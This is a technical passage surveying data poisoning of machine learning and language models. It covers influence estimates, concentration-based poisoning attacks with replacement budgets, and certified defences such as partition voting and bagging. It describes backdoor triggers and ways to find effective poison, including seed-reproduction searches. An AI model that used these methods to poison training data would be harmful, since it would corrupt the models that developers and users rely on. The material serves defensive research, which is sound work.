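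The effect of one image is far smaller than the effect of swapping half the dataset. If the effects of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images add up, then by these figures a typical image moves the output by about 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds. A developer would need about 86,000 runs with the image and as many without it to bring the noise in the comparison down to the size of the effect. Using the same seeds for both groups reduces the noise only if runs that share a seed stay close together.

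*Influence functions* avoid the retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to machine learning in 2017. Let g_train and g_test be the gradients of the loss on a training example and on a test point, and let H be the matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Removing the training example then raises the test loss by approximately

(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

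The training gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. Dividing it by the curvature gives how far the weights move, and multiplying by the test gradient converts that movement into a change in loss. The earlier proof for regularised convex models used the same argument with worst-case limits on the gradients and curvature. Here the gradients and curvature come from an actual model, so the result is an estimate for particular examples rather than an upper bound.

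The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for deep networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer another justification in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate how an example shifts the whole distribution of models that long training could produce.

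Subsampling uses one collection of models to estimate the influence of every training example. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of the data. For each training image, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. They found test images for which a single training image, often a close lookalike, changed the probability of a correct answer by 15 percentage points or more. The method is less suited to small effects. With 2,000 models, the standard error for one training image's effect on one uncertain prediction is about 2.4 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take more than a million models.

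### How well the estimates predict retraining

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked influence estimates against leave-one-out retraining on a small scale. They trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen passages, one at a time. Repeating this with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by estimated effect. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for an established method and 0.40 for their own, where 1 is perfect agreement.

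The effect of removing a large group of examples is easier to predict. The standard test retrains a model on random subsets, often half the data, and correlates the results with the summed influence scores of the examples in each subset. Vary and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.46 for influence functions on GPT-2, using five seeds per subset. Noise in the retraining lowers these correlations. With the seed noise they measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.77 with the average of five runs, and 0.48 with a single run.

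*MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative of the final result with respect to the weight given to each training example. It reports correlations near 1 between predicted and actual results after dropping a random 1 percent of the data, where earlier methods often scored below 0.4. The predictions get slightly worse when 20 percent is dropped, because they approximate a curved response with a straight line.

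### How uneven influence is

Li and colleagues also measured how concentrated influence is in a few examples. They used ten test passages and a larger training set of 232,585 passages. For each test passage, they removed the training passages with the highest influence scores, retrained GPT2-small with three seeds and recorded the rise in perplexity on that test passage. The last column of the table shows each further rise divided by the number of extra passages removed.

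| Passages removed | Rise in perplexity | Rise per extra passage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.87 | 0.0068 |
| 2,325 (1 percent) | 2.87 | 0.0009 |
| 23,258 (10 percent) | 7.87 | 0.00024 |
| 58,146 (25 percent) | 13.11 | 0.00015 |

On average, each of the top 128 passages mattered about 45 times as much as one in the last group. These figures are approximate because removing data also shortened training, which could itself raise perplexity. Removing the lowest-scoring 128 passages lowered perplexity by 0.07, so some training passages slightly harmed the prediction.

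An example can also influence how a model answers requests that look nothing like it. In OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, two attribution methods gave the same fine-tuning example the highest score for many sensitive queries. In this example, an assistant responds to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then complies. The queries concerned other subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and a search for similar examples did not retrieve it. Attribution may therefore help a developer find a harmful example once the model starts to misbehave.

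### Why the largest measured influence is not a cap

A small sample can easily miss influential examples. If none of 50 randomly chosen examples has a large effect, nearly 6 percent of the training set could still plausibly have one.

Even perfect measurements of every example would not solve the problem, because the cap covers all possible replacements and leave-one-out retraining only tests removing examples that are already there. If no clean example contains an attacker's trigger, these measurements can't show what adding one that does would do to the model. They are also made on a single training set, so they can miss poisoned examples that only work together, like the 250 copies of a phrase.

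A developer could also compute influence scores for invented examples to search for the most damaging one. Like an attack, this search can only give a lower limit on the cap. It may miss the worst examples, because the scores are least reliable for changes big enough to move the model far from its original weights.

### When a tiny change acts like a new seed

So far, influence has meant an average over seeds. With a fixed seed, individual predictions can be extremely sensitive to changes unrelated to the content of the data.

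Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, fixed every source of randomness and changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting models disagreed with one another about as often as models trained with different seeds. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small perturbations during an early chaotic phase of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this effect faded quickly as training went on. Hardt and colleagues' stability bound has a similar pattern, because a difference that arises early has more steps in which to grow.

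Replacing a training example usually changes the weights far more than altering the last digit of one weight does. If the fixed seed places that example in an early batch, the replacement may act like a new seed, whatever the example contains. Suppose a test image gets the right answer under half of all seeds. Swapping one harmless early example then changes the answer about half the time, so the fixed-seed cap for that answer is 1. The average over seeds hardly moves, because the swap changes which seeds give the right answer but not how many. A useful cap on an individual prediction in this kind of training therefore has to apply to the average over seeds.

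Some training is less erratic. *MAGIC* uses derivatives to predict the results of retraining, which would not work if those results jumped unpredictably after every small change to the data. Overall accuracy is also much steadier than individual predictions, as Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs showed.

An attacker who can reproduce the developer's exact run could exploit this sensitivity without knowing how to design poison. If one run in 1,000 gives the answer they want, they can try about a thousand harmless-looking variants of one early example, training a separate model with each, and submit a variant that works. A developer can prevent this search by choosing the seed at random after the training data are final.

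### What an average means for a single model

Most developers deploy one model, trained with one seed. A cap on the average over seeds does not directly limit that model's behaviour. For example, if a trigger works 5 percent of the time on average, it might work 5 percent of the time in every model, or every time in one model out of 20.

The developer can get a more useful guarantee by defining F as the probability, over seeds, that training produces an unacceptable model, such as one that obeys the trigger more than 1 percent of the time. If F is 0.02 on clean data and kc is 0.01, a poisoned training run has at most a 3 percent chance of producing an unacceptable model. But proving a small cap for this F may be harder because it involves a threshold.

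This definition also captures examples that make training less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples in MNIST whose removal greatly changed the variance of a model's output between runs but left the mean almost unchanged. Removing such an example would barely change a metric that averages the output, even if the example made extreme results much more common.

Alternatively, the developer could train several models with different seeds and answer each query with one picked at random. The system's behaviour would be closer to the average that the cap applies to, but training would take several times as much compute.

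## Can concentration help the attacker?

Concentration can help an attacker because, if a failure sometimes happens on clean data, most clean training sets are only a few replacements away from one that causes it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved this for any deterministic learning algorithm in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), partly by using McDiarmid's inequality. The attack does little harm if the cap is small, and a developer can weaken it by randomising training.

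### Counting the replacements

Suppose a model trained on clean data fails with probability p. A failure can be any definite outcome, such as misclassifying a particular input or having an error rate above 10 percent. For now, assume that the training set alone determines whether the model fails.

Let B be the collection of clean training sets that lead to failure. For any training set S, let D(S) be the smallest number of examples an attacker must replace to turn S into a member of B. If S is already in B, D(S) is 0.

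D is a function of n independent examples, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it. Its cap is 1, because replacing one example brings S at most one step closer to B or takes it at most one step further away. The sum of the squared caps is therefore n. Let M be the average of D over clean training sets. A failure means that D is 0, which is M below its average, so

p = P(D = 0) ≤ exp(−2M²/n), and therefore M ≤ √(n ln(1/p)/2).

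If clean training sets were further from B than this on average, they would land in B less often than they do. The inequality also limits how many of them are much further away than average. With probability at least 1 − q, D is below M + √(n ln(1/q)/2). An attacker therefore needs at most

√(n ln(1/p)/2) + √(n ln(1/q)/2) ≤ √(n ln(1/(pq)))

replacements to raise the probability of failure from p to at least 1 − q. The right-hand side is the budget in Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem. They used McDiarmid's inequality to bound the average distance and a related inequality of Michel Talagrand for the full budget, but applying McDiarmid's inequality twice gives the same result.

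With n = 1,000,000 and p = q = 0.01, each term on the left is about 1,517, and the budget is 3,035 examples, or 0.3 percent of the data. An attacker with no fixed limit can make the failure certain by replacing at most 1,517 examples on average.

The table shows how the budget changes with n and p when q = 0.01.

| Examples n | Failure in 1 of 100 clean runs | Failure in 1 of a million clean runs |
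|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 (3.0%) | 429 (4.3%) |
| 1 million | 3,035 (0.30%) | 4,292 (0.43%) |
| 100 million | 30,349 (0.030%) | 42,919 (0.043%) |

The attacker's budget grows only like √n, so it is a smaller share of a larger dataset. It also depends very weakly on how rare the failure is. For a million examples and a failure probability of p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the budget is about 15,300 examples, or 1.5 percent of the dataset.

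Every training set in B could have come from the clean source, so all the replacements have correct labels, and a developer who checked them would find no errors.

For some failures, the attacker needs a budget of about this size. Suppose the examples are a million fair coin tosses, and the model fails if at least 501,163 are heads, which happens about 1 percent of the time. To raise this to 99 percent, an attacker must be able to turn 2,326 tails into heads, compared with the theorem's 3,035. Other failures need far fewer replacements, as in the attacks on language models that used 250 documents.

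### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the failure has some chance of happening on clean data. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean data and the model never obeys it by accident, p is 0 and the theorem gives no budget. The developer is still at risk, because a real attacker can also write examples that the clean source would never produce.

A model's overall error rate doesn't determine p for a particular input. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs. If each input is misclassified after 1 percent of clean training draws, an attacker can pick any input and cause an error on it by replacing 3,035 of a million training examples. But if the classifier gets the same 1 percent of inputs wrong after every draw, p is 0 for all the others. Hanneke and colleagues point out that results of this kind don't establish what fraction of test inputs is vulnerable.

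The proof also needs the training set to determine the outcome. If training uses a random seed, an attacker who knows the seed can treat the procedure as deterministic. An attacker who doesn't know it can still target a failure defined by F, the average over seeds, such as F exceeding 0.5. But if a model misclassifies an input for 1 percent of seeds whatever the data, F is always 0.01, and replacing training examples cannot change it.

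Independence matters here too. In the earlier example of a scraper that collects 10,000 copies of one page, suppose the page contains an error half the time and the model fails if most copies contain it. Half of all clean training sets lead to failure, but an attacker would have to replace about 5,000 copies to make any of the others fail. With 10,000 independent pages, replacing a few hundred would be enough.

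### Finding the replacements

The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but the attacker still has to find them. The proof assumes an attacker who sees the whole training set and can search for the nearest member of B, which could take exponential time.

If the attacker doesn't know what causes the failure, random search is hopeless even for coin tosses. Starting from 500,000 heads, the attacker needs 1,163 more, but tossing 3,035 randomly chosen coins again typically changes the number of heads by only about 39. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that any search whose queries don't depend on earlier answers takes exponential time in general.

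A step-by-step search works much better. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to see later examples. The attacker goes through the training set in order, updating a forecast of the probability of failure that assumes the remaining examples will be clean. This forecast starts at p and ends at 0 or 1. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality uses the same kind of forecast.

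At each position, the attacker looks for an example that would raise the forecast by at least some amount τ, and inserts it if there is one. Otherwise, if the example that arrives would lower the forecast by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with one that does not lower it. The attacker leaves all other examples alone, and these each move the forecast by less than τ and don't lower it on average. If τ is small compared with p/√n, then by the Azuma–Hoeffding argument they are unlikely to lower the forecast from p to 0, so it almost always ends at 1.

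This attack needs many replacements when p is small, because τ has to be small too. It makes at most (2/p)√(n ln(2/q)) replacements on average, which is about 460,000 in the example with a million training examples.

Etesami and colleagues reduced the budget by measuring changes in the forecast as ratios. Their attacker intervenes when an example could multiply the forecast by at least e^λ, or when the arriving example would divide it by at least that much. If the attacker can compute the forecast exactly, it never reaches 0, so the failure always happens. The logarithm of the forecast rises by ln(1/p) in total. If K is the expected number of replacements, they contribute at least λK to this rise, while chance takes away at most λ²/2 per example on average. Therefore

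λK − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/p),

and the best choice of λ gives K ≤ √(2n ln(1/p)). In the example this is 3,035, twice the average for an attacker who sees all the data first. A polynomial-time version with estimated forecasts matches the budget of the original theorem up to a constant factor.

A polynomial-time attack can still require an infeasible amount of computation. The attacker must be able to sample clean data and run the training procedure on it many times. In the example, λ is about 0.003, so the attacker must initially estimate a probability of 0.01 to within about 0.3 percent of its value. One such estimate takes around 11 million training runs, and the attack requires new estimates at each of a million positions. This is feasible only for models that take very little compute to train, unless the attacker has a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

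Etesami and colleagues' attack also works on dependent data if later examples change in response to the attacker's replacements. If the scraper's later copies reproduce whatever the first copy contains, an attacker who inserts the error in the first copy needs no further replacements. An attacker who edits a finished dataset still needs about 5,000 replacements, because the later copies don't change.

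Sometimes an attacker controls certain data providers and cannot choose freely among the examples. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) showed that an attacker who controls a suitably chosen share s of the providers can raise the probability of failure from p to about p^(1−s) in polynomial time. With 10 percent of the providers and p = 0.01, the probability of failure rises only to about 0.016.

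Such an attacker is weaker because they must choose the providers before seeing the data. Suppose there are ten providers, and the model fails only if all ten submit a certain kind of example, which each does independently with probability 0.63. The model then fails with probability 0.63¹⁰, or about 0.01. An attacker who controls one provider can make it submit that kind of example every time, which raises the probability to at most 0.63⁹, or about 0.016.

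### Why a small cap still protects

The attack is consistent with the earlier bound of kc on the effect of k replacements, because a small cap makes large failures extremely rare on clean data.

Suppose c = a/n for some constant a, and define failure as F being at least t above its clean average. By McDiarmid's inequality,

p ≤ exp(−2t²n/a²).

The attacker's budget depends on ln(1/p), which is therefore at least 2t²n/a². Substituting this into the theorem gives

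√(n ln(1/(pq))) ≥ √2 × tn/a.

Under the cap, moving F from its average to the failure level takes at least t/c = tn/a replacements. The theorem's budget is always larger than this, so the theorem never guarantees an attack that the cap rules out.

For a million examples and c = 2/n, raising F by 0.1 takes at least 50,000 replacements, and the theorem's budget is at least 70,700. On clean data, the probability that F is at least 0.1 above its average is at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. A failure that happens 1 percent of the time on clean data can be at most 0.003 above the average. The attacker can make that failure happen almost every time with 3,035 replacements, but these can move F by at most 0.006. If F is an error rate, that is at most six extra errors per 1,000 inputs.

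Etesami and colleagues make a similar point about learning algorithms that provably tolerate poisoned data. Those algorithms limit the size of the error, while the concentration attack raises the probability of a yes-or-no event. That event may be minor, such as an error rate of 5.1 percent when the developer wanted at most 5 percent.

Large failures on clean data suggest that the cap is large. If F is at least 0.5 above its average for one clean training set in 100, then with a million examples the cap must be at least 0.00033. A lack of such failures doesn't show that the cap is small, as the rare-string example showed.

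### Why randomising the learner matters

Hanneke and colleagues asked how well any learner can do against an attacker who knows the test example and can replace a share η of the training data. The answer depends on the *VC dimension* d of the classifiers the learner is trying to match, which is the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a constant term, d is one more than the number of features.

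If some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, and a deterministic learner can achieve it. The result is very different when the labels are noisy and even the best classifier makes errors.

Suppose a learner sees n tosses of a coin and has to predict the next one. A deterministic rule predicts heads for some sequences and tails for the rest. A sensible rule predicts tails when every toss is tails and heads when every toss is heads. As the coin's probability of landing heads increases from 0 to 1, the probability that the rule predicts heads also goes continuously from 0 to 1, so it must equal one half for some coin.

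At that bias, the training sequences that lead to each prediction form a group with a total probability of one half. By concentration, almost every sequence is close to both groups. The attacker looks at the toss the learner has to predict, then moves the training data into the group that gives the wrong answer. With a million tosses, p = 1/2 and q = 0.01, this takes at most 2,302 replacements. The learner is then wrong at least 99 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more likely side would be wrong at most half the time.

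Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomised learners can avoid this. For the coin, the learner can draw a random subsample of about 1/η tosses and predict the majority. With 2,302 replacements, η is 0.0023, so the subsample has about 435 tosses.

Let F be the probability, over the choice of subsample, that the learner predicts heads. Replacing one toss can change the prediction only if that toss is in the subsample, which has probability 0.000435, and the other 434 tosses in it are evenly split, which has probability at most about 0.038. The cap for this learner is therefore about 0.000017, and 2,302 replacements can change F by at most 0.038. For a fair coin, the attack raises the error from 50 percent to at most about 54 percent.

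A smaller subsample would lower the cap further, but the learner would more often misjudge which side of a slightly biased coin is more likely. With about 1/η tosses, both problems add an error of order √η.

The defence works even if the attacker knows the learner's random choices, provided the learner computes F from the training data, draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if r is at most F. An attacker who knows r can change the prediction only if r lies between the clean and poisoned values of F. In the example, the probability of this is at most 0.038.

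Once r is fixed, the learner is deterministic, so the concentration attack would still nearly always succeed at some bias. But the coin's bias was set before the learner drew r, so it is unlikely to be the vulnerable one. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that for any learner with a guarantee against attackers who don't see its random choices, there is another learner that matches the guarantee with its random choices public.

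No learner can reduce the extra error on the coin problem below order √η. To do well without an attack, a learner must usually predict tails when the coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, is 1/2 − √η, and heads when the bias is 1/2 + √η. Its probability of predicting heads must therefore rise substantially over a range of width 2√η. Somewhere in that range, changing the bias by order η must shift this probability by at least order √η. An attacker who controls a share η of the tosses can imitate such a change in whichever direction makes the prediction worse.

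For a class of dimension d, the best achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best classifier in the class, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The formula comes from imagining d separate coins. Only about n/d of the training examples concern the coin the learner has to predict, so an attacker who concentrates on that coin can corrupt a share dη of those examples. With d = 100 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is 0.1, while the corresponding rate for noiseless data, dη, is 0.01.

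Majority voting doesn't extend directly to every class of classifiers, so Chornomaz and colleagues used a different randomised rule. It picks each classifier with probability proportional to exp(−u × its training error), where u controls how strongly the rule favours accurate classifiers. Poisoning a share η of the data changes each training error by at most η, so it changes the probability of choosing any classifier by a factor of at most e^(2uη). For N classifiers, they set u = √((ln N)/η), so the factor is at most 1.054 when N = 1,000 and η = 0.0001. For infinite classes, the learner first chooses a finite set of representative classifiers using a small random subsample, which probably contains no poison.

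The explicit upper bound on the excess error is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which is below 1 only when dη is less than about 0.000004. With a million examples and d = 1, that allows at most four poisoned examples. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, so the true constant could be much smaller than 36. Collecting more data doesn't remove the excess error if the attacker's share η stays the same, because for any learner there is a fixed data source on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many dataset sizes.

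## Can training be split into parts so that a cap holds by design?

Yes, a developer can divide the training data into m separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. One inserted or deleted example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than 1/m. But each model learns from only 1/m of the data, and every query has to go through m models.

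### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi built this defence for deep networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by m and use the remainder. Assigning examples to the parts in turn would not work against insertions, because one new example at the start would move every later example to a different part.

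Training also has to be deterministic, so that a model whose part has not changed always votes the same way. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds. The cap holds even if training is as sensitive to small changes as in the runs where altering the last digit of one weight led to a different model. One poisoned example may completely change the model trained on its part, but it doesn't affect the others.

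Replacing an example can change two votes, because the old and new examples may belong to different parts, so the cap for a replacement is 2/m. Changing only an example's label affects just one part if the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores labels, as a rule based on the sum of pixel values does.

### From votes to a certificate

The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. One example can change this prediction when the vote is nearly tied, but the cap on the vote share prevents this when the vote is far from a tie.

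Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 for "cat" over "dog". At worst, each inserted example turns one vote for cat into a vote for dog, which narrows the 110-vote gap by two. After 54 insertions, cat still wins by at least 126 to 124, but a 55th could tie the vote at 125 each. Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favor of the lower number, so the certificate covers 55 insertions or deletions if cat has the lower number and 54 if dog does.

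In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and a rival has v₂, the rival cannot win after

(v₁ − v₂ − b)/2

insertions or deletions, rounded down, where b is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest of these numbers is the certificate. Replacements count double, so in the example the prediction withstands 27 of them under either tie rule. Even a unanimous vote withstands only about m/2 insertions or deletions.

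The guarantee also applies when the developer has only the poisoned data. If the attacker inserted at most 54 examples, removing them would not change the prediction, even for an input that contains a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee protects against backdoors as long as the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

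### Counting examples or counting parts

Let F be the share of models that vote for cat. With 250 parts, replacing one training example can change F by up to 2/250, or 0.008. For a million independent examples, McDiarmid's inequality then gives a 95 percent range of ±10.9 around the mean of F, which is uninformative because F always lies between 0 and 1. The range is proportional to √n/m, where n is the number of examples and m is the number of parts, so the inequality gives no information when n is much larger than m², which is 62,500 here.

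The inequality gives a useful range if each part counts as one input. Given the number of examples in each part, the parts are independent, because each contains random draws from its own portion of the data source. F is then a sum of 250 independent terms, each either 0 or 1/250. The 95 percent range is ±0.086 around the average for parts of those sizes, however many examples the parts contain.

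The certificate requires neither calculation, since it uses only the cap and the votes. It also holds for dependent data, as long as tampering with one item affects only one part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, which may not be independent of one another.

### What the certificates are worth

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have correct, certified predictions.

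| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes withstood by half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the maximum certificate but weakens the individual models. The extra parts help on MNIST, where 50 images are enough to train a passable model. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they make the vote so inaccurate that the typical certificate shrinks.

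The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, this raises accuracy to 90.3 percent, and the predictions for half of the test images withstand 124 changed labels, nearly the maximum of 125.

### Voting over random subsamples

*Bagging* is an older method that trains each model on a random subsample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it. Each subsample consists of s random draws from the n training examples, and the same example may come up more than once. If an attacker replaces k examples, a subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^s. The probability that a newly trained model votes for a given class can therefore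 change by at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^s. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe as long as

2 × (1 − (1 − k/n)^s) < p₁ − p₂.

For a single replacement, the cap is at most s/n, where s is the size of each subsample and n is the number of training examples. If s stays fixed, the cap falls in proportion to 1/n. Jia and colleagues' default setting for MNIST uses s = 30 and n = 60,000. With these values, McDiarmid's inequality gives a 95 percent range of ±0.17, even when each example counts separately.

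With 50,000 examples, subsamples of 200 and probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28, the certificate covers 62 replacements. With fixed parts of the same average size, it covers only 27, because one replacement can affect two parts. But the developer has to estimate the probabilities by training a limited number of models. If 250 models vote 180 to 70, Jia and colleagues' procedure allows for sampling error and certifies only about 11 replacements. This calculation uses their default confidence level of 99.9 percent for all 10,000 test images together.

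On MNIST, with subsamples of 100 images and 1,000 models, bagging certified 91.1 percent of test images against 100 poisoned examples, including replacements. Fixed parts certified 92.1 percent against 100 insertions or deletions, but only 86.5 percent against 200, which is equivalent to 100 replacements because each replacement is one deletion and one insertion. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, fixed parts certified more than 46 percent of images against ten poisoned examples, while random subsamples certified less than 40 percent. The paper also reports that the failure probability of random subsampling accumulates as a deployed model answers more queries.

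### Getting more from the vote

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Wang and Feizi's earlier work with Levine reduces this worst case by letting parts overlap. *Finite aggregation* splits the data into md small pieces and uses each piece to train d of md models. Each model still trains on about n/m examples, and one example still affects a share 1/m of the votes, but the developer can now see how the d models that share a piece currently vote. If 60 percent of them vote for the winner and 30 percent for the runner-up, poisoning that piece can narrow the gap in vote share by at most 1.3/m, instead of 2/m. The certificate adds up the largest possible effects of k such pieces.

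*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two classes with the most votes, so models that voted for neither also affect the gap. If 250 models vote 100 for cat, 70 for dog and 80 for other classes, the first-round gap is 30. If 60 of the other 80 prefer cat to dog, the second-round result is 160 to 90, a gap of 70. An attacker could also try to knock cat out in the first round or get a different opponent into the second, so the certificate is based on the strategy that needs the fewest poisoned examples.

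Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several models on each part with different seeds and averaging their scores. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images whose predictions were both correct and certified, with training split into 50 parts. "Changes" are insertions or deletions.

| Method | Models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
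| Finite aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| 16 models per part, with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

The run-off itself needs no extra training. With 250 parts, training the models for a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, while finite aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours.

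These percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each test image, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions a single attack can change. The two approaches can give similar results. With 50 parts and one change on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9 percent of images separately, and an accuracy of 68.8 percent for the test set as a whole.

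### The cost in accuracy and compute

Wang and Feizi tested training on separate parts with a larger dataset, 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9 percent with three parts and 18.3 percent with 16, and even 16 parts can withstand at most eight insertions or deletions. Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. For example, the correct class was among the top 100 guesses for 97.0 percent of images with a single model and 83.2 percent with 16 parts.

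Splitting does not have to make training slower, because each model processes fewer examples. Wang and Feizi also made the models narrower, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 hours with 16 parts. Classifying the 50,000 test images took longer, at 119 seconds instead of 15. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that large ensembles may require a developer to store thousands of models and run them all for each prediction. Such ensembles may also need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

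In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence for a training set of n examples can withstand more than a constant multiple of n/s poisoned ones. If so, voting among models trained on separate parts of roughly s examples each would be close to the best possible defence.

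The argument for the conjecture starts with two data sources that require different predictions but produce the same example except with probability δ. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who changes about δn of n examples can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple problems, including classes whose inputs form round clusters. The conjecture suggests that the way to get better certificates is to learn from fewer examples. By changing only how they augmented the training images, Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without losing accuracy.

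Splitting also weakens attacks that are too large for the certificate to cover, because one poisoned example rarely controls a model. Wang and Feizi put a visible patch on 32 of the 1.28 million ImageNet pictures and relabelled them. The backdoor worked on 70.3 percent of test images with a single model and 22.5 percent when the training data was split into 16 parts. With 384 poisoned pictures, the defence was almost useless, lowering the success rate only from 98.3 to 97.3 percent. A one-pixel patch was harder to learn. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, it worked 67.4 percent of the time on a single model and 0.4 percent on the ensemble.

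A certificate could account for this if the developer could prove how much poison each model withstands. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does so for changed labels, and reports significantly better certificates for ensembles with few parts.

### Certified text

Each token a language model produces affects the ones that follow, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. Most requests also have many acceptable answers, so a guarantee that the text never changes may be stricter than necessary.

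*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties. A token is *stable* against k changes to the training data if no such changes can alter it. A response is *valid* against k changes if no such changes can make the model produce a specified harmful token or phrase. Both definitions count each insertion or deletion as one change, so replacing an example counts as two.

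One method fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model on each part of the data. The copies vote on the first token, the winner is added to the text, and they vote on the next token. The vote gap determines each token's stability certificate, and the certificate for a passage is the lowest among its tokens.

For validity, they calculate how many votes an attacker must redirect to a particular token. Suppose 20 models vote 10 for "Sorry", 6 for "I" and 4 for "You". Three changed votes are enough for "I" to win outright. "Sure" starts with no votes and needs six to win. The attacker can take five from "Sorry" and one from "I", which leaves no other token with more than five. To rule out a harmful phrase, the developer repeats the calculation for each of its tokens, assuming that the model has already written the earlier ones. The attack fails if at least one token needs more votes than the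 attacker can change.

In the largest test, an agent had to choose the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. They treated every other valid tool call as harmful. For the median request, an attacker would need to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or replace at least 125, to cause one of those calls.

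The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. It is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy, because there was no comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 models in parallel would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163.

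Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. They used 20 parts and three small models. The table gives the share of prompts certified for one of them, OLMo-1B.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token stays the same, with run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
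| First token is not the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| First token is not the harmful one, across 100 prompts attacked together | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

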